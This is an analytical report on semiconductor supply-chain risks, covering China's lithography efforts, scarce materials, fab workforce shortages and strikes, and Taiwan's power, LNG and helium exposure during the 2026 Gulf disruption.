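China has never received an EUV machine from ASML, because the Dutch government has blocked the sales since 2019 under American pressure. Chinese fabs use immersion DUV machines and print difficult layers in several passes. The chipmaker SMIC has come close to the density of 5 nm chips this way, but each extra pass takes time and has to line up with the earlier ones. Chris Mack, a lithography expert quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, said that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV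 is cheaper once a layer needs four.

Chinese organisations are working on several kinds of machine:

| Project | Reported progress | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| EUV prototype in Shenzhen | Finished in early 2025; produces EUV light | No working chips; optics behind Zeiss's |
| EUV light source from Langdao Silex, a start-up | Over 15 watts, shown in autumn 2026 | Three to five years from commercial use |
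| Immersion DUV from Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned firm | In production by July 2026 | Less productive than ASML's; still needs some Japanese parts |
| Dry DUV from SMEE, a state-backed toolmaker | New models shown in November 2026 | Cannot do the work of immersion machines |

The Shenzhen team included former ASML engineers and used parts from old foreign machines. According to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Langdao's light source is much too weak for mass production. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the light sources in ASML's early production machines produced 125 to 150 watts, and that Langdao seems to measure its output at the plasma, before any light is lost at the mirrors.

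China is further along with immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna would deliver its first machines to major Chinese chipmakers that year. The company plans about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML can make about 130 in 2026. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reports that some critical parts still come from Japan and that late deliveries by Chinese suppliers are holding back production.

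SMEE has made progress, but it is easy to overrate because the company's new machines are dry machines, a generation or more behind the immersion machines that SMIC uses for its best chips. SMEE says that more than 90% of the key components in the new machines are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). CSIS warns in *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* that earlier reports of domestic breakthroughs proved false and that China's 7 nm chips were made on stockpiled ASML machines.

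AI Futures Project used ASML's history to forecast when China will catch up. It judged that China's best immersion machine in 2025 resembled an ASML machine from 2007. ASML and its customers needed another 8 to 11 years to reach 7 nm with DUV, so China would reach it between 2033 and 2036. The Shenzhen prototype resembled ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5 nm production, so China would have EUV on a commercial scale between 2037 and 2039. A second method, which counts from the start of each country's EUV programme, gives 2038 to 2044.

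These dates are a reasonable starting point but probably too late. China knows which of ASML's experiments failed, has hired its former staff and can spend public money without expecting a profit soon. AI may also shorten the work on software, simulation and experiments, which AI Futures Project treats as a large source of uncertainty. Aishengna started production a month after the forecast and somewhat earlier than the 2027 date previously reported for such machines. However, Chinese fabs have preferred ASML machines whenever they could get them, which deprives domestic toolmakers of the practice they need. The number of wafers that SMIC runs through Chinese machines will be a better measure of progress than announcements at trade fairs.

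### Materials with few suppliers

The stock figures here are rough indications from past disruptions.

| Material | Main suppliers | How long stocks last | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, all Japanese | Weeks to a few months; it deteriorates in storage | Another maker's photoresist, after months of testing |
| Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) | Often a few months | Wafers from another supplier with spare capacity |
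| High-purity quartz | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, both at Spruce Pine, North Carolina | Several months across the supply chain in 2024 | Synthetic quartz, at higher cost, or quartz from elsewhere |
| Gallium | China, 99% of primary output | Unpublished; the metal keeps well | Gallium recovered at Western alumina plants; silicon in some power parts |
| Germanium | China, roughly 60%; also Canada and Belgium | Unpublished; the metal keeps well | Germanium from zinc plants or scrap; other infrared glass |

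Photoresist is the hardest of these to stockpile. Each type suits a particular light source and layer, and a fab that changes supplier may have to adjust its exposure and etching steps. China is especially dependent on imports. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese producers' share is below 1% even for the main DUV photoresists.

The five largest wafer makers have about 90% of the market, according to Akimitsu. They start with extremely pure silicon, most of which comes from Germany, the United States and Japan. China makes 87% of the world's silicon metal, but that share greatly exaggerates its control over blank wafers, because silicon metal is a cruder product used mostly in aluminium alloys, silicones and solar panels.

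Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, which wear out quickly. The quartz does not become part of the chip, but any impurities in it would contaminate the silicon.

Akimitsu lists gallium as an input to chips. Some kinds do use it, but an accelerator's logic and memory dies are made of silicon and don't need gallium. Transistor makers use tiny amounts of germanium, and making 2 nm chips requires temporary layers of silicon mixed with germanium. Some of the smallest electrical contacts inside silicon chips are made of tungsten, which comes mostly from China.

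Most gallium goes into parts other than processor dies. Gallium nitride switches convert electricity efficiently in some server power supplies, gallium arsenide lasers send data through short optical cables, and military radars use gallium compounds. A gallium ban would therefore not stop TSMC from making Rubin dies, though it could delay the power and networking equipment that data centres need to run them. It would hurt weapons makers sooner, because radars have fewer substitutes for gallium. Germanium improves optical fibre and is used in lenses for infrared cameras and missile seekers.

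Chipmaking depends less directly on rare-earth magnets, because they are used in the machines that make the chips. ASML began preparing for Chinese restrictions on them in early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers in 2025.

### Three scares that did not stop chip output

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. The chemicals included EUV photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers. In 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine shut two companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers of DUV machines. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine and closed both quartz producers.

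| Scare | Expected loss | Actual loss | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and South Korea, 2019 | 2.2% of Korean GDP if chip materials ran 30% short | No major production line stopped | Japan kept granting licences; Korean firms found other suppliers |
| Ukrainian neon, 2022 | About half the world's chip-grade supply | Prices soared; no major chipmaker reported a stoppage | Stocks, recycling and new output in China and South Korea |
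| Spruce Pine quartz, 2024 | 70% to 90% of the quartz for crucibles | No reported loss of chip output | Little damage to the plants; stocks outlasted the closure |

The Korea Economic Research Institute, a business-funded think tank, produced the 2.2% estimate. Japan approved its first photoresist shipments within about five weeks. Its exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea briefly fell to zero, but Samsung and SK hynix qualified domestic and other foreign supplies before their stocks ran out. It also helped that the photoresist rule covered only the EUV type, which Korean firms had barely begun to use. A ban on all photoresists would have been much harder to cope with.

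Ukraine's neon plants stayed shut, so chipmakers needed other sources. Companies had already begun to use less neon and look for other suppliers after Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 raised prices about sixfold. South Korean firms had started making neon before the 2022 invasion, and SK hynix said in October 2022 that it got 40% of its supply from South Korea. High prices did little harm because neon is a tiny part of a chip's cost.

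The danger passed sooner at Spruce Pine. Sibelco restarted production about two weeks after the storm, and crucible and wafer makers had enough stock to last much longer than that. Demand for wafers outside AI was also weak. If the floods had destroyed the processing plants or closed the railway for a year, they could have caused a shortage.

In all three cases, people treated a supplier's market share as the likely loss of chip output and ignored stocks, partial deliveries and substitutes. A government that raised an alarm whenever the supply of a material with few suppliers was threatened would have been wrong each time. But three cases cannot show that the risk is small, and none involved a total cut-off long enough to exhaust chipmakers' stocks and alternatives.

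A defective batch of chemicals can do more damage than a missing one. In early 2019, TSMC had to scrap a large number of wafers after finding an abnormal compound in a supplier's photoresist. The company estimated that this reduced the quarter's revenue by $550 million, or about 7%, though it expected to make up most of the loss later. The problem did not show up in market share or stock levels beforehand, and a larger stock of the same batch would not have helped.

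### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

Mineral refining is concentrated in fewer countries than mineral reserves are. China, for example, has only 1.3% of global cobalt reserves but refines most of the world's cobalt. Neon followed the same pattern before 2022. Much of the crude gas came from Russian steelworks, and Ukrainian companies purified it.

Ore must be mined where it lies, but companies can ship it to whichever refinery is cheapest. Large plants with cheap electricity and experienced staff win that business, and lax pollution rules may help them. A dominant refinery can cut prices until a newcomer gives up. Akimitsu reports that Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared.

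A country that opens a mine without a refinery may end up sending its ore to China. Mines also often take a decade or more to go from discovery to first production. Recovering gallium at existing alumina and zinc plants would be quicker, and Akimitsu cites an assessment that these sources could supply five times current production. Switching to a manufactured substitute doesn't always reduce dependence on China, which makes 91% to 94% of battery-grade synthetic graphite, a higher share than it has of mined graphite.

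The gallium market is small enough for a government to support. World output was 909 tonnes in 2025, which would be worth $909 million at an illustrative price of $1,000 a kilogram, or about as much as three or four EUV machines. Chipmakers could easily afford extra for a non-Chinese source, but no single buyer has much reason to pay it while cheaper metal is available, and no producer will build a plant without buyers. A government can encourage producers to build by guaranteeing a minimum price. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave a ten-year guarantee of this kind to MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California.

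## Engineers, technicians and construction workers

Chipmakers also need people to build their fabs and keep the machines running. TSMC used to build five or six factories a year. In September, its deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, said it was working on 25 at once, 13 of them in Taiwan (Taipei Times, 2026). SBS's *TSMC "AI 수요 폭발로 전세계 20개 팹 건설…그래도 부족* (2026), a Korean report of the same talk, put the total at about 20. Hou said the biggest obstacle in Taiwan and the United States was a severe shortage of construction workers.

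### Who builds and runs a fab

Process engineers adjust the manufacturing steps and find out why dies fail. Equipment technicians install, calibrate and repair the machines. Construction workers include electricians and pipefitters who know how to work in a clean room, where a badly made joint can contaminate a gas line. Packaging lines need similar workers. TSMC plans to open a training base for advanced packaging in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan.

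| Worker | Formal training | Further experience needed |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineer | A four-year degree, often followed by a master's or doctorate | One to two years for someone new to chips |
| Equipment technician | Anything from a ten-day course to a two-year degree | Often a paid apprenticeship; Intel's lasts a year |
| Electrician or pipefitter | Usually an apprenticeship of four or five years | Work on earlier clean rooms |

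The estimate for engineers comes from a 2023 US government survey of chip companies, cited in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026).

Engineers learn much of their skill on the production line. A written recipe gives the temperature, gas flow and time for each step, but two machines of the same model can produce slightly different results, and each one changes as its parts wear. After seeing thousands of bad wafers, an engineer may recognise which fault caused a pattern of defects without being able to explain how. Intel built new fabs to match a working one down to small details of the plumbing, a method it called Copy Exactly, because nobody could be sure which details mattered. Most companies also send experienced staff to a new fab, which leaves fewer at the old one.

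### Workers and vacancies by country

The SEMI Foundation, the charitable arm of an industry association, expects the industry to need 2.6 million workers worldwide by 2030. Its map shows 700,000 in China, 450,000 in the Americas, 271,000 in Europe, 146,000 each in Taiwan and Japan, and 104,000 in South Korea. These numbers allow only rough comparisons because definitions of the industry vary.

In Taiwan, for example, chip companies advertised an average of 47,000 jobs a month in 2026, over 20% more than a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *Semiconductor firms boost hiring, broaden talent search* (2026). That would be almost one opening for every three workers if the industry had only 146,000, so 104 Job Bank, the recruitment site that supplied the job count, must be including many more kinds of company.

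The same site found 12.5 openings for every applicant in construction and drafting and more than four for every applicant in technician jobs, compared with two across Taiwan's economy (黃, 2026, *半導體拚擴廠猛搶建廠工人 這職位平均年薪衝破172萬！百萬年薪職缺大公開*).

Taiwan's low birth rate will make hiring harder. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June that he feared a long-term shortage of engineers and technicians, according to Washinmura's *TSMC Chairman Wei Zhejia Warns of Engineer Shortage* (2026). South Korea has the same problem, with a fertility rate of about 0.75 children per woman in 2024.

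SEMI has forecast that by 2030 Europe will be short of more than 100,000 engineers and the Asia-Pacific region of more than 200,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*. Regional totals can hide surpluses at important companies. ASML announced in January 2026 that it would cut about 1,700 jobs, mostly in the Netherlands.

### The forecast of 67,000 unfilled American jobs

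In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics, a consultancy, forecast that the US chip workforce would grow from about 345,000 to 460,000 by the end of the decade. As Hujber explained in *Report outlines what to do about semiconductor industry labor shortage*, they expected about 67,000 of the new jobs to be at risk of going unfilled. This figure is a forecast, not a count of actual vacancies.

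So far, employment has fallen. *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026), from the staffing firm AMTEC, reports a drop from a peak of about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026. Those figures include jobs in other electronic components, so they don't match the forecast's starting point, but an 8% fall is hard to reconcile with rapid growth in chip jobs.

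In a newer and more alarming forecast, McKinsey, the SEMI Foundation and a federally funded training network estimated in July that American chip companies would need 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030, and that only about 62,000 would be available. Quinn's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* gives the shortfall as 127,000 to 157,000. The two ends of that range differ by about 30,000, close to the 31,000 workers expected from programmes funded by the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American fabs. The higher figure may therefore be the shortfall without those programmes.

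Both forecasts assume that companies build what they have announced and that workers keep choosing the same careers, though higher pay could change those choices. Quinn reports that Arizona could close its gap by attracting about 5% of engineers and 2% of technicians from related industries. The industry groups behind the forecasts also want more public money for training.

The shortage of engineers is better documented than the shortage of technicians. In the July study, 73% of employers reported significant difficulty hiring engineers, compared with 48% for technicians, and only about 3% of engineering graduates enter the industry. Short courses can train technicians quickly, sometimes faster than employers hire them. More than 900 people completed a ten-day course in Arizona that Intel and TSMC helped design, but Karsten and Koslosky found that many of the graduates surveyed were still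 looking for work because employers had slowed their hiring.

### What happened at TSMC's Arizona fab

TSMC planned to start production at its first Arizona fab in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed the start to 2025 and blamed a shortage of workers who could install advanced equipment. Construction Dive reported that the company was sending several hundred more workers from Taiwan.

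Local unions were furious. Their leader said Arizonans had been building fabs for Intel for 40 years and accused TSMC of looking for an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign labour, the Taipei Times reported. Arizona did have experienced fab builders, but Intel was expanding nearby and needed them too. In December 2023 TSMC agreed to rely more on local workers and to invest in training and safety, Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC and Arizona labor unions come to agreement*.

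The fab began volume production in late 2024, slightly ahead of the revised date. That October, Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, said early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. American workers can evidently run an advanced fab well, but they had a lot of Taiwanese help. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reported in May that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers were nearing the end of three-year postings there. The first fab employed about 3,000 people in 2025, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Create Up To 12,000 Jobs In US*, so it would be hard to replace the engineers all at once.

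TSMC still complains about a shortage of workers. In May it listed this among its main problems in Arizona, along with water and other utilities, complicated rules and slow visas. In June, according to Thubron's *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"*, Wei said that slow environmental permits and labour shortages would make it difficult to put 30% of the company's capacity for 2 nm and newer chips in the United States.

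These complaints have not been a reliable guide to delays. Wei said in June 2025 that he had told President Trump it would be "very, very difficult" to finish the Arizona expansion in five years, according to Fortune (2025). Seven months later TSMC brought forward the start of production at its second fab there from 2028 to the second half of 2027 (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026)). A company that wants faster permits and more visas has a reason to emphasise its difficulties, so progress in installing machines is better evidence of whether a fab is on schedule.

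### Visas and immigration raids

American chipmakers depend on foreign engineers. International students earned six in ten of the advanced degrees that US universities awarded in relevant subjects in 2024, according to Karsten and Koslosky. Industry representatives at their workshop worried more about losing these graduates than about finding technicians. Quinn reports that 35% to 40% of people finishing master's and doctoral programmes are expected to leave the country. In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, if the worker was outside the US.

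Immigration enforcement can stop work without warning. On 4 September 2025, agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia and detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Korean. Most of the South Koreans flew home about a week later, and Hyundai expected the plant to open at least two to three months late. The US and South Korean governments later confirmed that South Koreans could install and repair equipment on short-term business visas.

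The same could happen at a chip plant. TechRadar's *'We just don't see that there's enough technical people in the pipeline'* reported that Samsung and SK hynix were bringing in temporary workers from South Korea for their American projects. A raid would probably delay a new fab or packaging plant but not reduce current chip output, unless agents also detained people who kept an existing line running.

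In June, Taiwan's President Lai Ching-te described plans to ease work permit rules for foreigners, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026).

### Strikes at the memory makers

Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and both had serious pay disputes in 2026. Their workers wanted a share of the record profits from AI.

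| Date | Samsung | SK hynix |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Mediation has failed; unions announce a vote and possible strike dates | |
| 18 March | 93% of voters approve a strike | |
| 23 April | Rally at the Pyeongtaek plant | |
| 20 May | Tentative deal, hours before an 18-day strike | |
| 27 May | 73.7% of voters accept the deal | |
| 25 August | | Workers reject a deal by 25 votes out of 15,045 |
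| 16 September | | 57.1% of voters accept a revised deal |

Nearly 48,000 Samsung workers were due to strike, according to RTÉ's *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal* (2026). South Korea's prime minister warned that the strike could cost the economy up to 100 trillion won ($66 billion), Newsday (2026) reported. He was trying to prevent the strike, so his figure was probably high. Bloomingbit cited analysts who expected little effect on production. Samsung's workers also struck for several weeks in 2024, and the company reported no disruption.

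Before the April rally, the union's leader said that a single day would not disrupt production, according to Lee (2026). An 18-day strike might have done so, but the deal in May averted it.

The settlement caused resentment. It set aside 10.5% of the chip business's operating profit for bonuses. A memory worker earning 100 million won a year might receive about 600 million won in total performance pay, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung's strike-averting wage deal passes union vote* (2026). Staff elsewhere in the company did less well, and Tom's Hardware reported work slowdowns in Samsung's foundry and in the division that tests and packages HBM. Slowdowns don't require a formal vote, so anyone who stopped monitoring Samsung when the strike was called off would have missed them.

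The vote gave Samsung's customers about nine weeks' notice, enough time to bring deliveries forward or rearrange production. But HBM was so scarce that few could have bought much extra from other suppliers.

### Recruitment by Chinese firms and stolen secrets

Foreign engineers can teach Chinese companies skills that aren't in manuals. In 2017 SMIC, China's leading foundry, hired Liang Mong-song, who had worked on advanced processes at both TSMC and Samsung, as co-chief executive. SMIC was making 14 nm chips two years later. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, on suspicion of illegally recruiting engineers in Taiwan. Former ASML staff also worked on China's EUV prototype.

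Some employees take documents with them when they leave. In February 2025 a South Korean court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. Some cases involve companies outside China. That August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer and two others over secrets from TSMC's 2 nm process. The prosecutors said the engineer wanted to help his new employer, the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron, win orders.

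None of these cases is known to have stopped a production line. Theft mainly helps a competitor catch up, and the original owner can still make chips. Losing a whole team would do more immediate harm, particularly at a small supplier where only a few people know how to make a part. Companies rarely announce such losses, so a government will probably learn of one only if the company tells it.

### Whether automation will ease the shortage

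Robots already carry wafers around modern fabs, software schedules much of the work, and AI is taking on more fab work. According to 黃, AI can now help check the concentration of etching chemicals, which staff used to monitor by hand. Hou said TSMC was using AI to get more output from its production lines. Taiwanese manufacturers across many industries, including chips, put 78.9% of their new investment into machines as they struggled to hire (Shu, 2026).

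Automation has not yet reduced the overall need for workers. Another Taiwanese recruitment site, 1111, found that openings for chip engineers rose 12% in 2026 and those for packers and line operators rose 35%, while openings for software engineers fell 23% (聯合新聞網's *科技業職缺年增12.6% 半導體製造工作機會數3年成長近5成* (2026)). AI is also creating some jobs in the industry. AI-related work made up 23.9% of chip job openings in 2026, up from 15.8% in 2022 (聯合新聞網's *半導體職缺年增逾兩成 104《半導體業人才報告書》揭五大趨勢* (2026)).

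AI will probably help process engineers first, because fabs record huge amounts of data about each wafer and engineers spend much of their time searching that data for the causes of defects. It could also preserve some of what experienced staff know. Installing pipes and repairing machines will be harder to automate, and TSMC says its worst shortage is of construction workers. But AI is improving so quickly that hiring figures from 2026 are poor evidence of what fabs will need in 2030.

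### Which labour data give early warning

| Signal | Likely warning time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strike votes | Weeks; about nine at Samsung | Both disputes in 2026 ended without a full strike |
| Construction vacancies | A year or more before a fab opens | Companies can bring in workers from elsewhere |
| Visa filings | Months before staff arrive | Public US data cover only some types of visa |
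| Overseas postings | Months before a plant needs the staff | A rise can mean progress or trouble |
| Wages | Little | Pay usually rises after a shortage has begun |

Strike votes are the best of these for predicting a sudden loss of output, because the company and usually the date are known. Construction vacancies are more useful for judging whether new capacity will arrive on time. The ratio of openings to applicants is better than the number of openings, which also rises when a healthy industry grows.

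Job advertisements can be badly misleading about individual companies. Karsten and Koslosky found only 3,441 relevant US advertisements between January 2023 and April 2025. TSMC and Samsung were building large fabs but placed few of these advertisements, because companies hire most production staff late in a project. Headlines can also mislead. DIGITIMES's *半導體廠在台重金擴產 科技業缺工燒到產線、職缺年增35%* (2026) reported a 35% rise in vacancies, which matches the job site 1111's figure for packers and line operators. The site's figure for chip manufacturing as a whole was 24%.

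104 Job Bank found that Taiwanese chip companies' postings to the United States and Canada had reached their highest level in recent years. This could mean that the American plants are nearly ready for staff or that the companies cannot hire enough people locally. A local shortage is the more likely explanation if postings rise while local vacancies stay unfilled and the plants' opening is delayed.

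Automated monitoring may give labour too little attention. *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to find risks in chip companies' public documents and then ranks them. The system gives staffing risks a lower weight than geopolitical ones because, the paper reasons, staffing problems tend to stay local. This weighting is sensible for a company with many competitors, but a government monitoring HBM should give strikes a higher weight, because only three companies make it and two of them employ most of their workers in South Korea.

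## Electricity, gas and helium, and the Gulf disruption of 2026

A fab runs day and night, and Taiwan's state power company, Taipower, estimates that each one needs about 200 megawatts (MW), according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan expects power demand to increase by more than 5GW by 2030*. Nearly half of Taiwan's electricity comes from imported gas. In 2026 a war in the Persian Gulf cut off about a third of that gas, along with most of the helium that Taiwanese fabs use. Some reports said the island's chipmakers could keep running for only days or weeks.

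### What a voltage dip costs

Batteries and diesel generators can protect a fab's safety systems and its most delicate machines, but backing up all 200 MW would be very expensive. If the voltage drops for a fraction of a second, pumps slow down, plasmas go out and robots can stop with a wafer halfway into a machine. Engineers then have to check and recalibrate the machines before restarting them, so a fab can lose days of work from a dip too short to notice at home.

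An industry standard, SEMI F47, requires machines to keep running if the voltage falls to half its normal level for a fifth of a second, or to 80% for a second. Deeper or longer dips can stop them.

| Plant | Interruption | Damage the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba, Yokkaichi, Japan, December 2010 | 0.07 seconds | Flash memory shipments could fall by up to 20% for two months |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, South Korea, March 2018 | About half an hour | About 50 billion won ($47 million) |
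| Samsung, Austin, Texas, February 2021 | Weeks, after a winter storm | 300 to 400 billion won; 71,000 wafers affected |

The damage depends more on how many wafers were in the machines and how far along they were than on how long the interruption lasted. None of these plants made leading-edge logic, where each wafer is worth more. If a power dip ruined 10,000 nearly finished 3 nm wafers at an illustrative $20,000 each, the lost sales would be $200 million.

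### How much of Taiwan's electricity TSMC uses

TSMC's operations in Taiwan used an estimated 25.8 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in 2025, or roughly 9% of Taiwan's total. The estimate follows from their renewable electricity use, which was 2.94 billion kWh, or 11.4% of their total, according to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's Power Demand Hits 10% of Taiwan's Supply* (2026) gives a higher figure of 28.8 billion kWh, or 10.2%, because it includes TSMC's plants abroad. The 9% often quoted for 2024, for example in Clubic's *TSMC consomme 9 % de l'électricité de Taïwan*, also includes the overseas plants, so the Taiwanese share that year was somewhat lower.

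The chip industry as a whole uses much more. In December 2025 it used over 30% of the industrial electricity that Taipower tracks with smart meters, and its consumption was 10.8% higher than a year earlier, according to 台灣綜合研究院's *2025年 12月份 EPI電力景氣指數* (2026). Chip plants and AI data centres together could add about 5 gigawatts (GW) of demand by 2030.

Taiwan plans to meet much of this with more gas. TrendForce counts about 26 GW of new gas-fired units planned between 2026 and 2035, though some will replace old plants. The government has also drafted a law that would require more than 400 large industrial sites to install their own generating capacity. That would relieve the grid, but if companies chose gas generators, it would not reduce Taiwan's dependence on imported fuel.

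### Where Taiwan and South Korea get their power

Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026) still listed a review of whether to restart reactors as an open question in late November.

The Taiwanese fuel shares below are official 2025 figures reported in Infobae's *Taiwán asegura que su suministro de gas natural está "garantizado" hasta septiembre* (2026). The South Korean shares are approximate figures for 2024.

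| Source of electricity | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Over 47% | 28% |
| Coal | 35.4% | 28% |
| Renewables | 13.1% | 10% |
| Nuclear | 1.1% | 32% |

Neither country can import electricity from a neighbour, and both buy nearly all their gas as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled to −162°C for shipping. South Korea was one of the three largest buyers of LNG shipped through the Strait of Hormuz in 2024, according to BIC Magazine's *About one-fifth of global liquefied natural gas trade*. But its nuclear reactors run for about 18 months between refuellings, so it could lose a lot of gas and still keep its fabs running.

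South Korea has more trouble getting power to its fabs. Officials have estimated that the chip cluster planned at Yongin, south of Seoul, will eventually need around 15 GW, and local opposition has delayed some of the transmission lines that would supply the region.

### How long Taiwan's gas would last

Taiwan got 33.7% of its LNG from Qatar in 2025, 33.5% from Australia, 9.9% from the United States and 7.9% from Papua New Guinea. The law requires it to keep at least 11 days' supply, rising to 14 days in 2027 under rules adopted before the war. LNG is hard to stockpile because it slowly boils away and needs large insulated tanks.

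The figure of 11 days made headlines in March, but it is the time to survive only if every delivery stops. Taiwan receives about 30 LNG carriers a month, 10 of them from the Middle East, according to Tseng and Thompson (2026), in *Coal power 'last resort' if Middle East gas supply difficult*. If those 10 stopped and the other 20 kept coming, the stock would have to cover only a third of daily use:

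time to survive = 11 days ÷ (10 ÷ 30) = 33 days

That does not count tankers already at sea, replacement cargoes or idle coal plants. The government could also give the fabs priority. *CPC forecasts stable oil and gas supply, official says* (Kao, 2026) reported that the economy ministry equated 770 million kWh of saved electricity with 1.6 cargoes of LNG. At that rate, four or five cargoes a month would generate as much electricity as all of TSMC's Taiwanese plants use, although their suppliers need power too.

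In a blockade of Taiwan, by contrast, all 30 cargoes would stop and 11 days would be about right for gas.

### What helium does in a fab

An etching machine heats the wafer in a vacuum, where there is no air to carry the heat away. The machine clamps the wafer to a chilled plate and feeds helium into the narrow gap between them. Helium conducts heat much better than most gases and doesn't react with the wafer. Without it, parts of the wafer would get too hot and the pattern would be uneven.

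Technicians also use helium to test vacuum chambers for leaks, because its atoms can pass through holes that would block larger atoms. Other machines use it to carry reactive chemicals or flush them out. The president of Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, estimated that 40% to 50% of the machines in a fab use helium, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

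Newer chip processes need more helium. The head of the consultancy Fab Economics said in Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain* that a 2 nm wafer takes around 240 litres of liquid helium, up from 8 to 10 litres at 45 nm. The trend is believable, but the unit is almost certainly wrong. A litre of liquid helium expands to about 750 litres of gas, so TSMC's expected 2 nm capacity of 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 would use about 195 million cubic metres a year, while the whole world produced only about 190 million in 2025. If the estimate refers to litres of gas, it fits reasonably well with the chip industry's share of world consumption, about a fifth.

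### Why helium comes with natural gas

Helium forms as uranium and thorium slowly decay deep in the Earth's crust, and the rock layers that trap natural gas can trap it too. Qatari gas contains very little helium, but the helium stays gaseous when a plant chills the gas into liquefied natural gas (LNG), which makes it easy to collect. Qatar produces so much LNG that it became the second-largest helium producer. Helium production stops when the LNG plants stop, and no helium price is high enough to justify running an LNG plant for the helium alone.

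The United States sold about 81 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, while Qatar produced 63 million, Russia 18 million, Algeria 11 million and Canada 6 million. Their shares give an HHI of about 3,050 by country, well below the scores for HBM or CoWoS.

Helium stays liquid only near −269°C. Insulated containers keep it cold for around six weeks before they have to vent gas, so a container stuck in port gradually loses its cargo. Storing large amounts requires unusual geology, such as deep salt caverns. The US government kept a national reserve underground but sold it in 2024, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*.

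### The disruption from February to December

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran; the Strait of Hormuz soon closes to most shipping |
| 2 March | An Iranian drone attack shuts Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex |
| Later in March | Iranian missiles damage 2 of its 14 LNG production lines |
| June | The United States and Iran agree a truce; some LNG tankers return |
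| 7–8 July | Iran hits a Qatari LNG tanker; the United States resumes large-scale strikes |
| 10 July | China temporarily bans helium exports |
| October | The US Department of Energy lists helium as a critical material |
| November | Qatar's LNG exports reach their highest level since the war began |

Qatar's exports nearly stopped because tankers could not safely leave the Gulf and because the missile strike destroyed about 17% of the country's LNG capacity, which will take at least three years to repair. Business Today's *LNG traffic through Hormuz returns, but remains 80% below pre war levels* reports 18 Qatari cargoes in the first six months of the war, compared with 509 in the same months of 2025.

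The June truce raised hopes of a quick recovery. Qatar had been preparing to restart most of its production within two months, but QatarEnergy, the state company, halted the plan after the July tanker attack (Avcioglu, 2026, *Qatar pauses LNG output revival after tanker attack near Hormuz*). China imposed its helium ban three days after the attack. China produces little helium and imports much of what it uses (Li, 2026, *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist*), so the ban was mainly a way to keep scarce helium in the country.

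By September, crude shipments through Hormuz had recovered to around 80% of their pre-war level, but Qatar's LNG exports were still below a quarter of theirs, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026). LNG carriers are expensive and hard to replace, and Steptoe's *How The US-Iran War Is Shaping Qatar's Future* (2026) describes Qatar as slower than its oil-exporting neighbours to risk its ships.

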